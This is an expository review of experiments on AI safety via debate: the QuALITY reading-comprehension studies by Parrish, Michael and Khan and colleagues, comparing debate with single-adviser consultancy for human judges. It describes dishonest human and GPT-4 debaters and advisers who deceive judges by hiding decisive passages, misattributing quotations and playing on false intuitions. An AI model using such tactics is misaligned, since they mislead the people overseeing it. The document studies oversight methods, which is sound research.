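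In the dishonest rebuttal, the debater calls the honest argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and quotes a line that compares the passengers to "rabbits in a snare". The quote shows that the ship is a trap, which is true whichever answer is correct. A judge who read all four pieces closely had enough information to choose correctly.

The researchers read all the arguments about four texts to see what tactics the writers used. Writers defending correct answers mostly built their case around key passages, while those defending wrong answers used more varied tactics, including taking facts out of context and lying. The researchers didn't measure how often each tactic won, so these observations don't show which ones worked. The dishonest counter-arguments scored only a little lower than the honest ones, averaging 7.1 versus 7.9 on a ten-point scale of how close the writer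 had come to the best available argument.

The team hired 32 of 144 applicants as judges and kept the 16 who were most accurate in a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story. They answered once after seeing the first arguments and again after seeing the counter-arguments. On other questions, they saw only snippets. They gave each answer on a seven-point slider that also recorded their confidence, and they could abstain by choosing the middle position.

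At first, abstaining earned 15 cents. A slight lean towards an answer earned 30 cents if it was right and cost 5 cents if it was wrong. Judges with a probability $p$ of being right therefore gained by leaning when

$$0.30p-0.05(1-p)>0.15,$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 57%. Judges were more confident than the team had expected. Several explained that they disliked looking indecisive or thought that the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The team then raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and changed the other payments, which moved this threshold to about 71%. (The team, which worked in steps of five points, gives the two thresholds as 60% and 75%.) It also told the judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly.

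The final judgments were as follows.

| Incentive to abstain | What judges saw with the passage | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weak | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Strong | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

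When abstentions are excluded, the arguments, rebuttals and incentives each had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Under the weak incentive, 72.8% of judgments were correct before the rebuttals and 72.2% after them. Under the strong incentive, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the rebuttals, but it rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, when judges saw no arguments.

Under the weak incentive, judges who saw arguments were confidently wrong more often, and confidently right less often, than judges who saw only snippets. Under the strong incentive, arguments made judges slightly less likely to be either confidently right or confidently wrong. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when judges have little reason to be cautious.

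That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The harm under the weak incentive wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the arguments' effects under the two incentives. The strong incentive also came later, when the judges had more practice and had read the advice about abstaining. Among judges who saw arguments, the stronger incentive went with 7.4 points fewer wrong verdicts but also 7.5 points fewer correct ones, so by abstaining, judges lost about one correct verdict for each mistake they avoided.

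The judges' answers to a survey after the pilot were consistent with the earlier finding about length. Many said they used the snippets mainly to rule out an answer, and several said they chose the answer with the more detailed case.

### Why the arguments might not have helped

Time pressure explains little of why these debates failed to make readers more accurate. In the pilot for the one-turn study, judges were almost equally accurate with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the small gain from longer limits was largest for those who had no arguments to read. For the two-turn study, the team chose a five-minute limit because it was long enough for the slower of the accurate judges in the pilot.

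Other kinds of help can work within five minutes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. One group had five minutes for each QuALITY question, and another answered specialised exam questions. The assistant raised their accuracy by up to 36 points. The comparison with debate is loose, because the results for each task come from only four people, and the assistant could answer their questions and was not told to defend a wrong answer.

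The follow-up tested whether the first arguments had failed because they didn't respond to each other. It found no benefit from rebuttals, although 90% of the honest counter-arguments that the researchers checked, and 85% of the dishonest ones, clearly answered the argument they attacked. But the experiment couldn't test whether the threat of a rebuttal discourages lying. The first arguments came from the one-turn study, where nobody was going to reply, and the debate ended before anyone had to defend a counter-argument.

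Experiments with model judges suggest that competition during training can improve debaters' arguments even without rebuttal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, model judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. They were more accurate with debaters trained to win one-turn debates than with advisers trained for double consultancy, even though they saw the same format in both cases. Nobody has shown the same effect with human judges.

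A better explanation for the null results is that the judges could see the story. In the alien ship debate, a judge could have searched the text for "bounty" and found nothing. One participant in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues answered 89% of the QuALITY questions correctly in five minutes each without any help, about as well as people do after reading the whole text. Bowman and colleagues left this person out of their results because the experiment needed participants who lacked the assistant's knowledge. The two-turn study may have favoured people like this, since it selected judges by their accuracy after they looked at the story.

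Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so gave the arguments little attention. The survey of the one-turn judges is consistent with this. A direct test would hide the story and compare arguments with snippets alone. The judges in the two-turn pilot gave two answers before they saw the story, but the team used the pilot to select judges, set the time limit and pay the writers.

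Some of the questions were also poorly suited to debate. When a question asked about a story's mood, for example, the researchers sometimes found both answers defensible. They suspect such questions made the task especially difficult, but they don't report accuracy on them separately. Ambiguity can't explain most of the errors, though. Pang and colleagues found that individual readers rated 92.8% of HARD questions as having a single best answer, and readers without a time limit answered most of them correctly, so judges had plenty of room to improve.

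The evidence for an answer may be hard to present even when the answer is clear. Beth Barnes, replying to Bowman, described trying debates about a short story in the earlier OpenAI work. Debaters often couldn't say why they thought the text implied something, because their impression came from its style and word choice. Barnes added that when many lines each give a little support, the honest debater has to estimate how much each contributes. This could matter for QuALITY, where readers judged that 81.3% of HARD questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, which is more than three short snippets can contain. Still, Barnes guessed that the main problem in the one-turn study was that the debates were too short.

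Misleading arguments may still have affected judges despite the null results. Judges who saw arguments always saw an honest and a dishonest one together, so average accuracy would stay the same if the honest arguments corrected as many judges as the dishonest ones misled. The bonuses may also have favored the dishonest side, because a dishonest writer earned roughly four or five times as much for each win. In both studies, the people judging could already search the text and see the key quotations, and adding one argument per side, or one argument and one reply, gave them no detectable benefit.

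Bowman saw the one-turn result as only a very slight reason to think debate would be hard to use in practice. Paul Christiano replied that longer debates could probably handle these questions, and that it would be a much more significant finding if they failed. After the two-turn study, Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task with so little time and discussion. Michael and colleagues later hid the story from the judges, let them question the debaters, and allowed each debate to continue until the judge was satisfied. Judges did better with these debates than with a single adviser, but the team made all three changes together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

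## Long debates between trained debaters that helped judges

Michael and colleagues ran their longer debates at New York University between February and August 2023. Some of them had also worked on the short debates. Instead of freelance writers and online workers, they used 19 people who both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. Six were researchers on the project, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Judges' hourly pay didn't depend on their verdicts, but leaderboards ranked participants separately as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters.

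The judge began each debate by giving a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and in later rounds they took turns and could reply to each other. After every round the judge gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and chose whether to end the debate. The judge could also write questions or comments. The only parts of the story the judge saw were verified quotes, which the software also listed in story order. No judge was given two questions about the same story, since the first debate would have given away part of the plot.

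In the early pilot debates, the debaters, not the judge, decided when to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether a reply had settled a point, so they argued it again, and judges' basic misunderstandings went uncorrected. Honest debaters often agreed to stop too soon because they overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who hadn't read the story.

In the consultancies, a single adviser had twice as much space per round as each debater had, so that the judge could receive as much text as in a debate. The judge knew which answer the adviser defended but not whether it was correct.

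### One question in both formats

Michael and colleagues chose one question to show how the formats differ. In a story called "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge wavered for two rounds. In the third, the honest debater quoted lines in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and an official then blames the Cubans for the car. The dishonest debater had no rebuttal, and the judge stopped at 99% confidence in the correct answer.

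In the consultancy, the adviser was dishonest and kept returning to the line about the United States. The judge was suspicious and asked what an opponent would quote. The adviser mentioned that the Cubans were arrested, called this a "tough sell" as evidence for the other answer, and left out the planted invoice. The judge then asked for the story's opening and ending, which didn't help. After 11 rounds the judge was 60% confident in the wrong answer, and noted that the adviser might be hiding evidence.

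The scoring rule described earlier, $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, gives these two judges

$$\log_2 0.99 - 0.05\times 2 \approx -0.11 \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2 0.40 - 0.05\times 10 \approx -1.82.$$

The second judge would have done better by admitting ignorance after one round, for a score of −1.

A well-calibrated judge who stops at 90% confidence scores about −0.47 on average, and one who stops at 92% scores about −0.40. This difference is larger than the 0.05 penalty for another round, so a judge at 90% should continue even to gain only two percentage points of confidence. Judges often stopped earlier than that, and Michael and colleagues suspect this was because judging another round took effort that their scoring rule didn't account for.

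### Accuracy, length and confidence

The team also ran both formats with GPT-4, then a leading language model, in place of the human debaters and advisers, but the judges were always people.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
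| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, so if the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Dishonest human advisers deceived their judges 40% of the time. If half the advisers were honest, the formula for consultancy accuracy implies that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time.

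Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, although they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues think this is because a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone adviser has to prove everything with quotations. This fits the Pashkov debate, where the judge treated the dishonest debater's silence about the invoice as evidence.

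But debate also differs from consultancy in that the judge sees quotations chosen by people on both sides. Double consultancy provides this without rebuttal, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where the judge was a model, it closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Michael and colleagues did not test double consultancy, so some of their ten-point difference may not be due to rebuttal.

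With GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser was dishonest but only 74% of the time when it was honest. Participants learned that they could often expose a dishonest adviser by asking it to summarize the whole story or assess the other answer.

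Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate (78% with GPT-4, 84% with humans) and consultancy less accurate (80% with GPT-4, 74% with humans). This matters for the case for debate because AI debaters will keep improving. However, neither change is statistically significant on its own. The two changes differ by 12 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. The comparison also doesn't isolate skill, because GPT-4's developers had trained it to be helpful and honest.

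Judges were best calibrated in human debates, but in every condition they were overconfident when they felt nearly sure. Judges who ended a human debate at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. When their confidence was below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

Overconfidence helps explain why the average score in human consultancy was worse than the −1 a judge would get for admitting ignorance. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged about −0.83 before the length penalty. The actual average was slightly below −1 even without that penalty.

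### What went wrong in 24 debates

The table below lists the researchers' labels for the wrong verdicts, and some verdicts have several labels. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates, which leaves 24 wrong verdicts, and the published percentages match whole numbers of debates out of 24. About 25 consultancies ended in a wrong verdict.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
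|---|---|---|
| The honest side didn't present important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
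| The question had a false premise or a plainly wrong answer | 13% | 4% |
| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| The judge changed sides and stopped immediately | 8% | 4% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The honest side said something false and the judge found out | 8% | 4% |
| The question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Even an attentive judge would have found the session hard to follow | 4% | 4% |
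| The answer required large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | – | 52% |

Each label covers between one and eleven debates, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Rhetoric and style account for two debates. In another seven, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition, such as the expectation in the greenhouse example that a sealed room on a ship means infection. So at most nine of the 154 debates, or about 6%, were labelled as mistakes caused directly by the dishonest debater's persuasion.

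That figure probably understates how much misleading arguments contributed. When a dishonest adviser hides the decisive passage, the labellers blame the adviser's concealment, but when a dishonest debater hides it and the opponent fails to produce it, they blame the honest side. Michael and colleagues expect the 52% in consultancies to get worse as advisers become more skilled, and the 46% in debates to improve. This is partly reasonable, since only a debate contains somebody with a reason to find the missing passage, but the dishonest side may behave the same way in both. The four researchers who did the labelling had also taken part as debaters and judges, so they weren't neutral.

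Stopping too early is the easiest cause of judges' mistakes to fix. In a debate about a story called "The Avenger", the question was whether the narrator still has feelings about a man he kills or has become purely logical. The honest debater quoted a passage about the narrator's tears. The judge stopped after one round, 70% confident in the wrong answer, guessing that the debaters would have little to add. Six of the debates that judges got wrong ended after a single round, and two more ended as soon as the judge changed sides. If another round had led the judges to the right answer in all eight, accuracy would have risen to about 90%.

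More rounds don't always help, though, as a four-round debate about the story "Stalemate in Space" shows. A woman named Evelyn gets into an enemy compound as a dancer, and its telepathic commander, Perat, probes her mind. The question is what their relationship is like. The correct answer is that Perat trusts Evelyn because she has fooled him, and the wrong answer is that he manipulates her because he has read her true thoughts.

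1. The dishonest debater quoted a line saying that Perat never took "his probe from her mind". The honest debater quoted another saying that he "had accepted her at her own face value". The judge saw gaps in both cases and leaned towards the wrong answer, at 65%.
2. The dishonest debater said that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her father, Lord Kane. The honest debater quoted a passage showing that the memories Perat had read were artificial, and also claimed that a different woman had shot Kane. The judge moved to 75% for the correct answer.
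3. The dishonest debater argued from the text that Evelyn and Perat were alone on the balcony at the time of the shooting. The honest debater insisted on the other woman. The judge noted that nobody had shown Perat reading Evelyn's true thoughts, but went back to the wrong answer at 67%.
4. The two argued about the woman again. The judge decided that the dishonest debater had the better proof and stopped at 99% for the wrong answer.

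The judge's score was about −6.8. Stopping after the second round would have given about −0.5.

According to Michael and colleagues, the honest debater lost because they chose to lie and the opponent pointed it out. The lie was unnecessary, since the identity of Kane's killer has little to do with whether Perat trusted Evelyn. By the end, the judge had stopped asking for the evidence that the wrong answer required and was ruling on a side issue. The dishonest debater therefore won by refuting a lie, which debate is supposed to reward.

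Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule automatically against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because imperfect honest debaters sometimes misread a story, but most judges still punished obvious lies heavily. In one debate, about a story called "Jupiter's Joke", an honest debater mistakenly said that some emeralds were on Jupiter rather than Mars, then admitted the error. The judge called it a lie and assigned the wrong answer a 90% probability. This kind of failure should become rarer as honest debaters improve. Until then, a dishonest debater could exploit it by steering the argument towards details that the opponent is likely to get wrong.

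### Objections and replies

habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the study on an AI alignment forum and was puzzled that dishonest advisers had deceived judges only 40% of the time. An adviser who said nothing would seem to leave the judge guessing, and so win half of the time. Michael explained that the judge could see which answer the adviser had to defend, so silence would have looked dishonest and the judge would have picked the other answer.

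Another reader thought the study was in effect a negative result, because the gap was small, the p-value was only just below 0.05, and the paper compared four conditions without saying whether it had corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers had not, but they replied that human debate against human consultancy was the main comparison and the one where they had expected a clear difference from the start. They added that the sample was small because each human debate took about two hours of people's time in total. Some of the researchers had already reported, in the titles of two earlier papers, that debate didn't help, which counts against the reader's suggestion that academics will present any result as a success.

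The reply about the main comparison is fair, but the evidence is still fragile. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% confidence interval for debate's benefit at about 0 to 21 percentage points. By the same test, one more wrong verdict among the 154 debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. Later experiments make a real benefit more likely. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate raised judges' accuracy and consultancy didn't.

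The conditions weren't fully comparable, because the team introduced consultancy only in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, and participants joined and left between spring and summer. It's unclear which format this favored. Judges of consultancies had more general practice by then, but they were still learning how to question a lone adviser. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for which judge gave each verdict, the difference between human debate and human consultancy was still just significant (p = 0.0487). This adjustment accounts for differences in skill between judges, but not for learning over time or changes in who was debating. The team also held several debates about most stories, and sometimes about the same question, so the verdicts weren't fully independent.

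The judges were also unusually good. They learned the right answer after each session, met regularly to discuss lost debates, and had argued the dishonest side themselves. Two judges, both authors of the paper, were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, while the others were right in about 80% of theirs. One of the two argued on the forum that more careful judging could raise accuracy in debates to 90% or more, but that many of the mistakes in consultancies would remain because the judge had to outmanoeuvre the adviser. That is plausible, but if accuracy in debates depends on careful judging, ordinary raters might fall short of the 84% that these trained and motivated judges achieved.

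Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule out a very effective dishonest strategy that their debaters never found or gave up on too easily. Reading the transcripts doesn't settle this, because somebody would have to invent the better strategy and then guess whether the judge would have fallen for it. Twelve student debaters working for a few months are a weak test compared with an AI system that trains on a huge number of debates. The team proposes building such systems to find out, and not relying only on models trained to be honest, since that would handicap the dishonest side. The bias-inducing tactics in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* give the worry some support.

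The OpenAI team hadn't found a way to overcome obfuscated arguments, but these weren't a significant problem in these debates. This is only mildly encouraging, because a false claim about a short story, unlike a flaw in a long argument about physics, usually conflicts with a passage that a careful reader can find and quote.

The topic limits the result in other ways. Judges had no opinions about the stories beforehand, and the text they couldn't see takes only about half an hour to read. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to test a wider knowledge gap, with debates about computer code and judges who couldn't program. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about the project, the speaker said the human result covers only one domain. When asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would encourage manipulation, the speaker said the method has to rely on the opposing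 debater to point out manipulation, with help from rules that the judge enforces.

### Why the short debates had failed

Michael and colleagues drew questions from the same source as the two earlier studies but reached the opposite conclusion. Their design differed from those of the earlier studies in several ways.

| | One turn | Two turns | As long as the judge wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges saw of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per judgment | Only the debaters' quotations |
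| Exchange | One argument each | One argument and one counter-argument each | 2.7 rounds on average |
| Judge's part | Choose an answer | Choose an answer or abstain | Ask questions, give probabilities, decide when to stop |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | Practised debaters and researchers |
| Comparison | The story with snippets | The story with snippets | A single adviser |
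| Effect of debate | No clear benefit | No significant effect | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues emphasise three of these differences. The first, and probably the most important, is that these judges couldn't skim the story.

The second difference is that a debater in the long debates, unlike the short ones, could never be sure of having the last word. Another round was always possible, so a debater who invented a plot detail risked having to defend it. Michael and colleagues think this pressure may have led debaters to lie less, though they didn't count the lies in either kind of debate. The number of rounds alone can't explain much, because the average long debate was not much longer than the two-turn format.

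The third is that judges could steer the debate. Bowman had predicted after the one-turn study that longer debates would be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence them. In the Pashkov debate, for example, the judge said what was missing from each case, and the honest debater supplied it in the next two speeches. The confusion in the pilot debates without a judge's comments also suggests that steering helped, but the team tried those informally and reported no accuracy figures for them.

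The debaters also had competitive experience, so they were used to finding the weak point in an opponent's case, and the judges had far more practice and feedback than the online workers. The two-turn study had selected capable judges and still found no benefit, which suggests that capable judges alone aren't enough.

The comparison groups may matter more than any of this. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who didn't, while Michael and colleagues compared two opposed debaters with one unreliable adviser, so both findings can be true. The short studies might have found debate superior if they had included a group with a single adviser. In the long study, judges who saw only quotations might have matched the 84% or even beaten it, but the study had no such group.

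Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset, so other researchers could run the missing comparison fairly easily by showing new judges the quotations without the arguments.

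## AI debaters selected for persuasiveness

Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 wrote the arguments, but their AI debaters quoted little and were bad at misleading judges. Khan and colleagues then ran the first large study with AI debaters and human judges, and deliberately made the debaters more persuasive. Their method did not depend on which answer was correct, so it should make judges less accurate if persuasive skill helps dishonest debaters more than honest ones.

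### Three rounds, a hidden story and 21 judges

The debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading language model at the time. Both could read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, while the judge saw only the debate. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote at the same time, in at most 150 words each. The single adviser in a consultancy had 300 words per round, so that judges in both formats received a similar amount of text. Software highlighted verified quotes in green and others in yellow.

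Khan and colleagues chose their questions more strictly than earlier studies had. They used only questions that every reader without a time limit answered correctly and called unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the readers with a time limit answered correctly. This should raise the highest accuracy judges can reach, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of Michael and colleagues.

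The team hired 30 people with good reasoning skills and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the correct answers afterwards. After another week of testing, it kept 21, choosing those who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. It did not select for accuracy, because nobody would know the right answers in real use. The 21 judges then gave 953 verdicts on 47 new questions, without learning whether they were right.

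| What the judge saw | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Only the question and the answers | 60% | 48% |

Debate beat consultancy both when the human judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the AI between rounds (p = 0.048). These two results are firmer evidence than the single comparison by Michael and colleagues. The 60% baseline for unaided people is less reliable because it comes from a separate run with 24 other questions.

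It is also unclear how much the arguments contributed. Sixteen judges answered a survey midway through the project, and 13 of them said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### Keeping the most persuasive of 16 arguments

Best-of-N sampling is used to make debaters more persuasive. In the main human experiment, $N$ was 16, and each argument was produced as follows.

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its next argument, and the software checks the quotations.
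2. A second model, called the preference model, reads each version without access to the story. The opponent's reply is replaced with a placeholder that simply claims to be right.
3. The preference model gives the probability that it would choose this debater's answer.
4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

In one debate about a narrator's opinion of a man called Gorb, the preference model scored one version at 99.98% and another at 95.3%, so the first was the better candidate. Both sides use the same procedure, which does not reward being correct.

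Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. To compare many debaters on one scale, the team used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share of debates equal to

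$$\hat\omega_1=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

The ratings are the numbers that make these predictions fit the observed win rates best. Only differences between ratings matter, so the team set Claude 2.1, another language model, to zero when it wrote just one version of each argument. On this scale, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions scored 141, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 versions scored −60. The predicted win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo is therefore

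$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(-60-141)/400}}\approx 0.76.$$

Selection helped the weaker model a lot. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 77% of debates against itself when it had 16 versions to choose from and its opponent had one. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions won only 53% against itself with four, and 32 versions were no better than 16. A debater's persuasiveness depended more on which model it was than on how many versions it chose from.

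### Why persuasion helped in debates and hurt in consultancies

To see how persuasiveness affects accuracy, Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament. They built the debaters from four language models with different amounts of selection, and had some revise their arguments after a critique. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but in consultancies they became less accurate as selection made the advisers more persuasive.

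The result for debate is easier to understand if each debater has two ratings, $E^C$ for arguing the correct answer and $E^I$ for arguing the incorrect one. When two copies of a debater meet, the model predicts that

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E^I-E^C)/400}}.$$

Judges' accuracy depends on the gap between the honest and dishonest sides' ratings, with a gap of about 200 points corresponding to 76% accuracy. If selection added 100 points to both ratings, accuracy would stay the same. It rises only if the honest side gains more, and in the tournament the gap grew with overall skill.

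Quotations may explain part of this. The more persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotes, and invented fewer. The honest debater usually has better passages to choose from, so a preference for genuine evidence should help that side more.

In consultancies, selection helped dishonest advisers more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. There is also a simpler, arithmetical reason for accuracy to fall. If judges agree with advisers in a share $w$ of sessions, and half of the advisers are honest, then

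$$\text{accuracy}\le 1.5-w \quad\text{for } w\ge 0.5.$$

When advisers win 80% of the time, judges can be right at most 70% of the time. Debate has no such limit because exactly one side wins each debate, so the rise in debate accuracy is more informative.

Both trends were measured with model judges, not people. The debate trend held with three models as judge, so it is less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4-Turbo. However, when the team used a different preference model, GPT-4-Base, to select the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately and the link between skill and accuracy was weaker. Some of the benefit may therefore depend on the same model selecting and judging the arguments.

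The closest test with people used two less persuasive debaters, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60), on 32 other questions. People judged these debates less accurately than any of the debates between GPT-4 models. This fits the trend, but the models may also differ in how well they find evidence. People were about equally accurate with both of the weaker debaters, even though their ratings differ by 139 points, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

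The team's other experiments with human judges give little sign that selection itself affected accuracy. Across these experiments, the GPT-4 debaters ranged from no selection to best-of-16, and people who read finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time. The questions, prompts and word limits also changed between experiments, which could have hidden a modest effect.

Model judges also made mistakes that people mostly avoided. Swapping the order of the two answers could reverse a model's verdict, and in about a quarter of the reversals GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident in both verdicts. It also favoured longer arguments when debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, which is why the main experiments had strict word limits. Longer arguments also won more often with human judges in the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, so people may share this weakness.

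### What misled people in 161 verdicts

The human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times. For each error, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and labelled the causes. They published percentages, which are consistent with 57 wrong verdicts in debates and 104 in consultancies. The table converts these percentages to counts, and a verdict can appear in several rows.

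| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates (57) | Consultancies (104) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side chose its quotations badly | 38 | 13 or 14 |
| The honest side didn't answer its opponent properly | 15 | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 15 | 5 |
| The judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 14 | 11 |
| The answer required large inferences beyond the text | 8 | 4 |
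| Even an attentive judge would have found the exchange confusing | 5 | 1 |
| The judge relied on a false intuition | 3 | 3 |
| The honest side didn't address the judge's question | 3 | 3 |
| The judge selected the wrong answer by accident | 2 | 3 |
| The judge made an invalid leap of logic | 1 | 4 |
| The honest side used unverified quotations | 0 | 3 |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | – | 77 |
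| The judge believed a dishonest adviser who had no plausible evidence | – | 15 |

The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater overlooked a decisive passage or kept repeating an earlier quotation. One example is a debate about what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul tells the narrator that he is researching for a "meat trust" that deals in human flesh, and the narrator says that he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The correct answer is that Paul is looking for a source of protein, and the wrong one is that he is scouting for tourists.

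The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's reply and claimed that Paul had said it. The honest debater objected but kept quoting Paul's line without the words around it, so the judge couldn't tell who was speaking. A slightly longer quotation, starting with the narrator's question and the words "I asked him", would have made this clear. In the last round, the dishonest debater invented a version of the conversation in which the narrator's question led to the line about tourists.

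The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because the dishonest debater's statement was fully highlighted as a genuine quotation. The highlighting was a safeguard against invented quotations, but it also led the judge to trust the debater's false claim about who had said the words.

In consultancies, advisers most often misled judges by leaving things out. In one story, nobody in a small town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The correct explanation is that he is a visitor from another star, and the wrong one is that he is using a false name. The dishonest adviser quoted the post office worker and the police, who didn't know the name, and claimed that this pointed to an alias, although they wouldn't know the name of a visitor from another star either.

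The judge noticed this and asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor using an alias. The adviser never mentioned a line in the story about centuries of travel from a home near the star Canopus. The judge decided an alien was unlikely and chose the false name, again with 55% confidence. The question was a good one, but the judge could not tell whether the story had no evidence of an alien or the adviser had hidden it.

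A successful deception can count as the honest side's mistake, as in the labelling by Michael and colleagues. For example, the Tangier debate serves as an example of the honest side using evidence poorly, although the dishonest debater misattributed a quotation in every round. Many of the 38 verdicts blamed on badly chosen quotations could be similar cases.

### Questions from judges and the value of confidence

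Human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising because judges who asked questions could steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. The result is evidence against Michael and colleagues' suspicion that such steering helps. But these debates always ended after three rounds, so the experiment didn't test whether it helps to let judges decide when to stop.

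Judges' confidence was more useful. They reported it in steps of 5 points, up to 95%. In debates with finished transcripts, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

Out of 100 such debates, judges would get about 88 right and 12 wrong. The threshold keeps about 61 of the correct verdicts and four of the wrong ones, and discards the other 27 correct verdicts and eight wrong ones. It would have excluded both judges in the examples above. If the verdicts served as training rewards, the threshold would cut the share of rewards for wrong answers from 12% to 6%. But it would also reward debaters for making judges confident, so the improvement might not last once training began.

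The human judges were underconfident in debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts. Judges could report at most 95% confidence, even when they were certain, which may account for some of their underconfidence. During training, the team first showed judges a score designed to reward honest confidence, but many thought the best strategy was always to report the maximum. The team then removed the score and had judges play a calibration game instead.

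Pooling the verdicts of several judges on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a newly generated debate, so the gain may have come from correcting careless judges or from giving the honest side several chances to find the right quotation.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue

Khan and colleagues take the growing advantage of honest debaters as weak evidence for debate's central assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They add that this evidence applies to debates about QuALITY stories. At least three features of the experiment favoured the honest debater.

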